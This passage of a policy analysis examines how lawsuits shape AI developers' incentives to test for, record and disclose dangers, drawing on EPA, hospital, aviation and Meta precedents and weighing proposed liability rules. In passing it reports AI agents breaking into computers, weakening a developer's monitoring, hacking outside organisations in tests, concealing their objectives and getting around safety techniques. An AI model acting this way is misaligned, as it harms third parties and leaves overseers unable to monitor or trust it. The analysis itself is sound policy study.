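Stafford explains a company's decision to report itself by comparing the reduced fine for confessing with the full fine multiplied by the chance that an inspection reveals the violation. Suppose the full fine is $100,000 and the reduced one is $10,000. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, silence costs $30,000 on average and the company should confess. If the chance is 5 percent, silence costs $5,000 on average, which is less than the reduced fine, so the discount gives the company no reason to confess.

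Stoner and Miller describe two campaigns in which the EPA raised the chance of discovery while offering lower penalties to companies that came forward. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for reporting violations and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve of the companies reported violations. In Missouri, most rock-crushing businesses had skipped required tests of their dust emissions. The agency gave them three months to come forward and pay a smaller fine. Forty-five companies admitted violations at 70 plants, paying about $20,000 each on average. In the national survey, 90 percent of auditing plants said that finding violations before an inspector did was a very important reason for their audits.

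A company can report a violation without fixing its causes. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed hundreds of American industrial plants from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised the EPA that they would police themselves. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, compliance improved among self-policing plants that regulators kept watching, but not among those that had promised only after the agency threatened to punish them. Short argues that a threat turns self-policing into a cat-and-mouse game. The two researchers measured compliance after the promise, so we cannot infer from their results how many companies would have reported themselves if nobody had been watching.

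Companies also tend to self-report minor violations. Stafford cites an analysis of EPA cases by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, such as a failure to file a required report. A developer that publishes a long list of incidents may also be disclosing mostly minor ones, and readers can't tell from the length of the list alone.

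### Hospitals that admit their errors

Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered compensation, even though a patient who learns of an error has a reason to sue. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares the health system's claims before and after this change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

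| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Monthly liability costs fell by 59 percent after the hospital began its programme of disclosing errors. The estimates are imprecise. The fall in claims could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 56 percent, although the low end of the range for lawsuits was 42 percent. Malpractice claims were also declining across Michigan late in the period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement the programme caused. The most cautious reading is that the hospital disclosed its errors without paying more in total.

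Few frontier developers could copy this result directly. The Michigan health system employed its own doctors and insured itself through its own company, so it could decide to pay on its own. It also knew who its patients were, while a developer whose agent has damaged strangers' computers may not know whom to compensate. The health system offered money when it disclosed harm. A developer that only publishes an incident report gives victims evidence for a lawsuit without offering them compensation.

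### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has a different arrangement, which protects people who report safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report these problems to NASA instead of to the FAA, their regulator. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports and publishes what it learns. Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

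A pilot who broke a rule can also avoid a penalty by reporting it, even if the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* and the conditions that NASA publishes, this works only if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
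- the pilot sent the report within 10 days.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The 10-day reporting period runs from the violation, or from when the pilot became aware of it or should have. A pilot who chooses not to notice a mistake therefore gains no extra time, unlike a developer under California's SB 53, whose reporting period starts only when it discovers an incident.

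NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, but nobody knows how many it would have received without the waiver. Because the waiver protects reporters from FAA penalties but doesn't protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits, it is evidence about penalties and careers more than about tort liability.

### Meta's research on its own users

The public knows more about Meta's research than about any AI developer's, mainly because employees leaked documents and courts ordered the company to produce others. After the two jury verdicts of March 2026, Vanian (2026) wrote in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that such research "can become a liability".

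In 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project. Reuters found this account in November 2025 in a court filing by American school districts suing the company. The filing alleges that Meta dismissed the result internally as a product of negative media coverage, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Litigation is an unlikely explanation, because the main wave of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had not yet begun. If the method was not the real reason, bad publicity is a more obvious explanation.

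Meta's lawyers became more involved in its research after Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021. Within weeks, they proposed new rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, according to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress and that The Washington Post reported on in September 2025. The lawyers suggested that researchers could reduce the risk from such research by involving a lawyer, so that their communications would be privileged, or by describing their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

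One of the employees, Jason Sattizahn, said that his boss ordered him to delete the recording and written notes of a teenage boy's claim that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality. The boy had told researchers this during an interview in Germany. Meta said that any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children's data. If Sattizahn is right, Meta did something close to what Developer D did. Under Meta's explanation, privacy law required the company to delete evidence of a danger.

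After families had sued, Meta's lawyers advised removing research findings. That advice, which Judge Williams ordered Meta to disclose, is still the strongest evidence that liability shaped research. The California courts that saw no misuse of privilege did not find that the advice had a purpose other than reducing legal risk. It is unknown how many studies Meta never started.

### What frontier developers publish

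Frontier developers have published a good deal that plaintiffs can quote. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had released details of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Eight states sued the company over its safety claims on 14 October, and on 20 October it described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its monitoring. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic had also disclosed three hacks of outside organisations by its models during tests.

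A company trying mainly to avoid creating evidence would be unlikely to have published these 19 cases. But OpenAI had strong reasons to speak after July, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack on its servers, officials were asking questions, and customers wanted to know whether the agents were safe to use. The 19 cases are fewer than a quarter of the more than 80 losses of control that, according to California, OpenAI has admitted. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI held back the worst cases.

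In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI also published findings that could be used against it. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The lawsuit concerned this same danger, and any later plaintiff can use the estimate to show that it was foreseeable. OpenAI also reported that its newer model handled such conversations much better, which helped its defence.

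The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed many of the criteria and the group of companies, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

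Lawsuits may well explain some of this, though not necessarily lawsuits over injuries. Developers that trained on copyrighted books have legal and commercial reasons to say little about their data. The individual scores are harder to explain by liability, because IBM got 95 while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each, and all three do business under the same American tort law. Their customers differ much more, since IBM sells mainly to large organisations that ask for documentation.

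### Softer safety commitments

Developers have also weakened some of their safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its framework, which was not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models if its competitors kept going.

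Both companies gave competition as the reason. Legal risk could also explain the changes, because a broken promise can now violate SB 53 and help a plaintiff. The timing only weakly supports this explanation. Anthropic made its change within two months of SB 53 taking effect, but OpenAI made its own more than five months before the governor signed the law. Anthropic also promised at the same time to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. A company trying to leave less evidence would be unlikely to do that, though one that wanted to describe its conduct instead of making promises about it might.

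Competition does not fully determine what developers do. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

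### What staff say about publishing research

Employees of AI developers have described pressure over what they may publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that rivals could copy or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. The concerns they described were about competition and reputation rather than legal liability.

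The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 after telling colleagues that the economic research team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company, WIRED reported in December 2025. WIRED also reported that a senior executive, Jason Kwon, wrote in reply that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. The research was about AI's effect on jobs. People cannot sue a developer in tort for making their profession less valuable, so fear of such suits cannot explain much here.

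Neither report describes lawyers stopping a safety test. Lawyers presumably review system cards and incident reports before publication, as they do at most large companies, but changing a report's wording is much less harmful than preventing the test.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Securities law gives a company selling shares a strong reason to disclose its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who sue over a material omission from the registration statement do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. A clear warning is one of the company's best defences, because investors cannot easily complain about a danger the company disclosed before they bought.

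Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), some specifically enough to interest an injured person's lawyer. Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

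In other admissions quoted by ABC News, the company calls its safeguards against misuse "incomplete" and acknowledges that people have circumvented them. It also says its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

The admission that circumvention has already happened is probably deliberate. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialised. Google had found a flaw that exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. According to the investors' complaint, an internal memo from legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and executives decided not to disclose the flaw. Alphabet's next reports to investors said that there had been no material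 change to its risks. The company settled in 2024 for $350 million. Withholding the finding to avoid scrutiny had exposed it to a different kind of liability, to its own investors.

Securities law requires companies to disclose only some of what they know. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the prospectus closely, argues that it plays down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. On this view, the company wants investors to see it as a normal business. A prospectus also describes risks in general terms. Developer A could warn investors that its agents "may access systems without authorisation" without disclosing that they broke in 3 times per 1,000 errands, unless omitting the figure made the warning misleading. The law also doesn't require companies to run any tests, so it leads to little disclosure of dangers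 that nobody has looked for.

It is also unclear how much of the candour is due to the law. Nolan points out that Anthropic has long been vocal about the risks of its own models, so it might have said much of this anyway.

### Is there direct evidence that lawsuits reduced testing?

No public document or testimony appears to show that a frontier AI developer cancelled a safety test, or avoided recording its result, because it feared a lawsuit. No statistical study appears to have measured such an effect. People who worry about this effect usually reason from other industries. Eberly, for example, writes after the Meta verdicts that legal risk may make some leaders less willing to support research on how AI affects users, but does not name a project that a developer dropped.

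The lack of an example is only weak evidence that no developer has skipped a test for legal reasons. A manager who does so has an incentive not to write the reason down, and a lawyer's advice to skip the test would normally be privileged. The suits against AI developers are also recent, and few have reached the stage where plaintiffs can question the people who decide what to test.

Meanwhile, other explanations fit much of what developers have done.

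| Explanation | Conduct that supports it | Conduct that it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | OpenAI and Anthropic tied weaker commitments to what rivals do; DeepMind held back papers | Anthropic delayed training a model on its own |
| Reputation | DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look weak | OpenAI published 19 embarrassing incidents |
| Regulation | Chemical companies reported thousands of studies when fines fell; factories audited to stay ahead of inspectors | OpenAI softened its framework before SB 53 became law |
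| Liability | Meta's lawyers advised removing findings; some factories avoided audits for fear of legal use | OpenAI published data on suicidal users while families were suing it |

The explanations overlap in practice because a damaging test result can drive away a developer's customers, attract a regulator and help a plaintiff at the same time. A company that hides the result to avoid one of these consequences also helps itself avoid the others. Liability might therefore strengthen a decision that managers would have made anyway, which is roughly what Ramakrishnan suggests about market pressure.

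Comparing different dangers would help show whether lawsuits are the main thing discouraging testing. Families have sued repeatedly over suicides and almost never over biological weapons. If lawsuits were the main deterrent, developers should have tested and published less about self-harm after August 2025, while their work on biological weapons continued as before. OpenAI instead published more about self-harm, but public anger over the deaths could have outweighed its lawyers' caution, and one company's choice cannot settle the question. A better test would need a list of the evaluations each developer had considered and rejected, with dates, and no developer publishes one.

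## Rules that would reward finding and reporting danger

Legislators and scholars have proposed several rules that would change what a developer gains or loses by looking for danger. The testing model gives a rough way to compare them. With its original numbers, a developer expects to pay $3.0 million if it does not test its agent and $3.2 million if it tests and makes any necessary repairs. In the model, victims win 30 percent of the time against a developer that never tested (q0) and 60 percent of the time against one that tested and made a partial repair (q2). A rule that closes the $0.2 million gap makes testing the cheaper choice.

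### Protection in return for compliance

A safe harbour's effect on testing depends on what a developer must do to qualify. If the law fully protected any developer that tested and repaired its agent, testing would be the cheaper choice, at $2.0 million. If the law instead protected any developer that published a safety plan, whatever tests the plan contained, the developer could leave out the test, save the $2.0 million, and still owe victims nothing.

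The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) created a defence that directly rewards testing. Since January 2026, courts may not hold a defendant liable under the statute for a violation that the defendant discovered through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from others. Discovery in an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence does not require the company to report or repair what it found. Under a separate provision, however, the attorney general cannot sue a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of receiving notice and changes its policies to prevent another.

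The Texas defence matters less than it seems. It applies only when the attorney general sues under the statute, so it leaves q0 and q2 unchanged. An injured person can still sue for negligence and ask for the test results. Most of the statute's prohibitions also require intent. For example, nobody may develop an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime or self-harm. A company with that aim would be unlikely to need a test to discover it. If a company's agent broke into computers by accident, the company has probably not violated the statute.

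Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a larger reward. The government would authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Ball wants several of these bodies to compete on price, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because he doubts that a central regulator could keep up with the technology. He would also regulate companies rather than individual models. Developers update models almost weekly, so an approval would cover only the version an official saw.

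In the model, certification lowers q2, and it would make testing cheaper if q2 fell below 0.5 and the certifier required a break-in test. But Ball's protection would not apply to the break-in example, because the user gave the agent an innocent errand and did not misuse it. The stranger could still sue, and the developer would gain little legal protection by looking for dangerous behaviour that no user asked for.

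#### What happened to California's SB 813

California considered a version of this idea and then removed most of the reward. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, SB 813, and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), explains that the original bill gave developers a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence also covered companies that used a certified model. In the staff's example, a company puts self-driving vehicles on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and the family of a pedestrian killed by one cannot sue.

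The staff warned that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine its dangers, since their findings might prove intent. The same problem affects any safe harbour with an exception for deliberate or reckless harm. Once carelessness no longer leads to liability, almost the only thing that can make a company liable is evidence of what it knew. The staff also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract customers.

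Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted clearer definitions of terms like "heightened care". The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of care, and argued that victims should not lose their rights if the standards turn out to be bad. Fathom argued for the bill. It said that a jury without technical expertise decides what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt, perhaps ten years after the developer chose its tests, which is too late to guide anyone. Fathom wanted experts to set standards in advance and keep updating them, while still letting plaintiffs take their cases to court.

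In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that contrary evidence could overcome. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different form of legal protection. The bill versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later dropped the presumption too. On 24 August 2026 they also removed a proposed state commission and the minimum safety standards it would have developed. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still objected to the bill.

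The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge developers market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result of the verification. Developers do not have to hire one. If a developer is sued over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

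This changes little, because a developer could already present an audit as evidence of care. The provision also requires only that an audit was performed, so a developer could cite one that its agent had failed, although the plaintiff would then read the findings to the jury. The law might still encourage some testing if official recognition made jurors trust auditors more, since a modest fall in q2 would be enough.

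Connecticut's legislature passed a similar measure in 2026. Fathom describes it as a pilot that allows up to five verifiers and that the University of Connecticut will evaluate. BABL AI, an auditing company, notes that developers can use verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage but not when the state enforces the law. CBIA, the state's main business association, complains in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that this is not "a true legal safe harbor". Virginia has only ordered a study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026).

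#### Immunity for publishing documents

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would protect developers that publish the right documents. It concerns "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from conduct by an autonomous model that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it:

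- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety protocol and followed it before release;
- published a report summarising its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the company's testing procedures and an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model proved dangerous, and the bill prescribes no test. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably expect that model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Under a more demanding alternative, a developer that had written a protocol could qualify by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation or by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice.

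For harm on this scale, SB 3444 would reduce both q0 and q2 to almost zero unless the plaintiff could prove intent or recklessness. The best proof of recklessness would be a bad test result that the company had ignored. A developer with a thin protocol and no alarming results would therefore face the least risk of liability. The bill would still make developers' promises and summary results public, which is somewhat useful in a state without a disclosure law, but it would take away victims' compensation in exchange.

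OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), but critics found it unusually permissive. The bill missed several committee deadlines, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that on 22 May 2026 the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, where many bills die.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, has the same weakness. It would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, unless the developer was reckless or worse. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model, including its known failures, and update them within 30 days of discovering an important new one. A developer that had not discovered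 a failure would not have to update anything. Senator Blackburn's office has published a draft that would instead make developers liable for harm to businesses and consumers and restrict "unconscionable" limits on liability. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an injured person's suit |
|---|---|---|
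| Texas AI statute | In force since January 2026 | None; the testing defence covers only the attorney general's suits |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | An audit is relevant evidence |
| Connecticut pilot | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Verification is admissible evidence |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill; back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 | Would bar most claims over critical harm |
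| Federal RISE Act | Bill, introduced in June 2025 | Would bar many claims over professional use |

No enacted law in the table gives a developer immunity from an injured person's claim. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* explains that, in data-breach cases, Ohio gives companies with adequate security controls a full defence to tort claims, while Connecticut lets victims sue but generally rules out punitive damages. Connecticut's compromise would suit AI testing better. Developer A still faces some risk of punitive damages because its report proves that it knew about the remaining break-ins. A law could remove that risk for developers that test, tell a regulator and make a reasonable repair, and the stranger would still receive full compensation.

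### Confidential incident reports

A protected reporting system would let a developer tell a government body what went wrong without creating an admission that plaintiffs could use in court. Congress created one for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under the Act, nobody may obtain a company's report to the government in discovery or use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The same protection covers drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare the report. Other records, such as the company's ordinary logs and emails, remain open to discovery.

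That Act covers attacks on companies in critical sectors, not dangerous behaviour that a developer finds in its own model. A version for AI could work like NASA's system for pilots. The developer would send its analysis of the break-ins to a neutral body, which would remove the company's name and publish the lessons. The stranger could not see the analysis but could still use the logs of the attack, question the engineers and have an expert examine the agent.

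In the model, this lowers q2, the victims' chance of winning. If keeping the analysis out of court cut q2 from 60 to 45 percent, testing would cost 1 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.45 × 20) = $2.9 million, slightly less than not testing. How far q2 fell would depend on what the law protected. A rule as narrow as the one for cyberattacks would leave Developer A's test report open to discovery, because A ran the test to decide whether to release the agent, not to prepare a report for the government. The jury would still see the count of 12 break-ins per 1,000 errands.

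A broader rule could also protect the results of tests done before release. This would give developers a stronger reason to test, but it would hurt victims unless they got something in return, such as a guaranteed right for the plaintiff's expert to run the agent under controlled conditions. Courts often refuse such access now. The right would also help victims of developers that had never tested. Even a small rise in q0 would make testing the cheaper choice.

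Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation. America has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an unusual attack might identify the company. Still, a published lesson would warn other developers even if readers guessed its source.

Companies might also abuse the protection by labelling ordinary engineering documents as part of a report. The cyberattack law limits this by protecting only documents with no other purpose. It also prevents a company from using its report in its own defence, so a developer that wanted credit for its diligence would have to produce its ordinary records and let the plaintiff examine them.

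A related proposal would protect researchers outside the company. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. This would let outsiders look for dangers the developer had decided not to study, and their findings would help victims prove their cases against a developer that had not tested.

### Extra damages for not looking

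The law could instead make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of danger. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several penalties, each of which would apply only after a developer had committed a tort.

Under the first rule, a developer that injured someone and did not discover the incident and disclose it to the public or the government would pay damages beyond compensation, either to the plaintiff or to the government. A milder version would penalise only a developer that had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. This version seems better, because a developer that monitored its agents carefully might still miss an unusual attack. Either version would fix a weakness of SB 53, under which a company that never discovers an incident never has to report it.

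The second applies to a developer that had not regularly employed competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate risks of the relevant kind. This could cover Developer C, which never tested for break-ins. The third would make officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophic harms if the company had not employed such outsiders.

Ramakrishnan also suggests penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to adopt a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer was using, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm. Officers and directors could also be personally liable. This would make a competitor's good practice close to a rule, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. It could spread good safeguards quickly, but it could also lead developers to copy one another's checklists.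 And unless the law covered only published safeguards, a company could be penalised for not using one that a competitor had kept secret.

Extra damages multiply the cost of not testing, and with the model's original numbers a small multiplier is enough. If awards against developers that didn't test were 7 percent higher, not testing would cost $3.21 million, slightly more than testing. But developers pay extra damages only when victims win. For a danger so new that q0 is only 0.1, not testing costs $1.0 million, and awards would have to more than triple to make testing cheaper. For slow-acting harms that victims can hardly ever prove, no realistic multiplier would be large enough.

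Personal liability addresses a different problem, which is that managers who skip a test may have left before anyone is hurt. Directors could not pay for a catastrophe, but fear of losing their savings might make them ask whether anyone had tested for it. Companies usually insure their directors and promise to cover their legal costs, so the penalty would have little effect unless the law restricted both. Personal liability might also lead directors to hire an evaluator with a good reputation and an undemanding method. Ramakrishnan's requirement of credible independence is hard to meet because many evaluators have ties to the developers.

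Larger damages can also make a company in financial trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets learns that its model has caused $8 billion in damage. Its shareholders will get nothing once the victims have sued. The company could rush out a new model with a 25 percent chance of earning $6 billion and a 75 percent chance of causing another $10 billion in damage. Society would lose $6 billion on average. But the shareholders would have a 25 percent chance of keeping $3 billion and nothing more to lose, so the gamble would be in their interest.

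For these reasons, Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties can fully offset the incentives liability creates. The penalties would work best against a developer that could afford to pay and had ignored a danger its competitors were already testing for. Break-ins by AI agents have been such a danger since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Strict liability

Weil and the Future of Life Institute propose making developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. In the model, this rule raises both q0 and q2, which makes testing the cheaper choice as long as victims can usually prove causation.

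The institute's model bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies only to harm above any one of these thresholds:

- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- $1 billion in property damage.

The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, so small injuries might add up. If users ran a million errands a day, and Developer A's agent broke into 3 machines per 1,000 errands and did $2,000 of damage each time, the damage would total $6 million a day and reach $1 billion in less than six months. Ordinary negligence or product law, which the bill leaves in place, would still govern a single ruined computer.

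The bill would hold liable only companies that train or control frontier models, not the businesses and people who use them. A developer that published its model's weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. Victims could bring class actions, and the company could not force them into private arbitration or make its business customers cover its losses. No state appears to have enacted the bill.

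Ramakrishnan's first objection to strict liability is that developers might withhold useful models. The model bill reduces this problem by exempting smaller harms. But the objection still holds for a model that could both help cure diseases and cause a catastrophe.

Another objection is that plaintiffs' lawyers have less reason to investigate what a company did wrong if they can win without proving it. Under negligence they have to investigate, and what they find can damage the company's reputation or prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan himself gives this objection little weight. He thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good case spend more on it for the public's benefit, and he points out that lawyers still look for evidence of wrongdoing because it can lead to punitive damages.

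Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy is harder to answer. He argues that strict liability gives a company little reason to limit a catastrophe that would ruin it anyway. He adds that a negligence rule gives the company's own lawyers a stronger case for better testing, because they can tell managers it might save the company in court. Under strict liability, the lawyers could still argue that testing prevents accidents, but that argument is weaker for accidents the company could never pay for.

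This objection has less force for harm that a developer could pay for. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so strict liability would give it a strong reason to prevent one. For larger harms, legislators could require insurance. Trout proposes a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet this requirement by using an insurer that it alone owned. Trout also finds that this kind of insurance works best with strict liability.

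Insurance would change the result in Ramakrishnan's example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Suppose the developer had to buy $50 billion of cover at a price that matched the risk. The premium would be $500 million with the $10 million safety programme, which leaves a 1 percent risk, and $50 million with the $200 million programme, which leaves a 0.1 percent risk. The developer would save $450 million in premiums by spending another $190 million on safety. An insurer could charge these prices only if it could measure the risk, so it would probably insist on seeing test results. But nobody has much experience of pricing such risks, and an insurer that charged the same premium for either programme would remove the incentive to spend more on safety.

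Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, even if the developer was not reckless. If a break-in caused $2,000 in harm and carried a one-in-ten-million chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, the punitive award would be $20,000. A company would then pay for catastrophic risk while it still had money. But courts would have to estimate those odds from very little evidence, and a punitive award of ten times the compensation exceeds what the Supreme Court usually allows.

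None of these replies removes the need to prove causation, so a strictly liable developer can still gain by not creating test records. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove what happened inside a developer's laboratory. Its bill would relieve them of proving carelessness or a defect, but they would still have to show that a particular company's model caused the catastrophe.

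### Compulsory testing by outsiders

Ramakrishnan concludes that frontier developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and that government officials or independent experts should check their work before anyone is hurt. He had changed his mind since 2024, when he wrote in a newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature and recommended building on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous abilities were emerging while understanding of AI safety was still at an early stage.

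A duty to test removes the developer's choice about whether to test, which is what causes trouble in the model. The developer must spend the $1 million on the test, and if the result is bad, ordinary liability already gives it ample reason to repair the agent. An outside tester would also have its own copy of the result, so a company like Developer D could not erase it.

Illinois's SB 315 would require outside audits and incident reports from frontier developers that earn more than $500 million a year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency would enforce it, and injured people could not sue under it. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments requested by the emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others postponed the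 bill's effective date to 2028 and clarified that it creates no civil liability. It is unclear whether the governor has signed it.

Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law on 4 June 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that the draft would have federally licensed verifiers monitor frontier models for catastrophic risks. If a verifier found a violation or an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and participating states, which could ask a court for an order or penalties. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom (2026) describes as a plan for a competitive market of independent verifiers.

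Outside testing can fail too. A verifier that depends on developers for its income may be reluctant to give them bad news, even if its fee does not depend on the result. A public agency could weaken that pressure by assigning verifiers to companies at random. Compulsory tests may also become outdated, and a regulator can only require a test for a danger that someone has thought of. Developers would still need a reason to look for other dangers, so a testing law would work better if developers also faced extra damages for failing to investigate.

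If legislators made outside testing compulsory, developers would probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return. The Texas seat-belt case shows the risk of agreeing, because Honda's compliance made its lack of testing irrelevant. A presumption of care for AI developers would do less harm if it covered only the dangers the outside testers had examined, and if companies that withheld a result lost it.

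The table compares the designs, assuming that each works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Testing | Recording | Disclosure | Repair | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for publishing documents | Little reward | Detailed records remain risky | Public summaries | Little reward | Little or none without recklessness |
| Protection for certified developers | Rewards the tests that the certifier requires | Rewards records for the certifier | Mainly to the certifier | Rewarded up to the certified standard | Reduced for protected claims |
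| Confidential incident reports | Some reward | Makes candid analysis safer | To a neutral body, which publishes lessons | Helps competitors repair their models too | Full, but may be harder to prove |
| Extra damages for not investigating | Strong reward if victims can win without records | Rewards proof of having looked | Rewards reporting incidents | Indirect reward | Full or more, while the company can pay |
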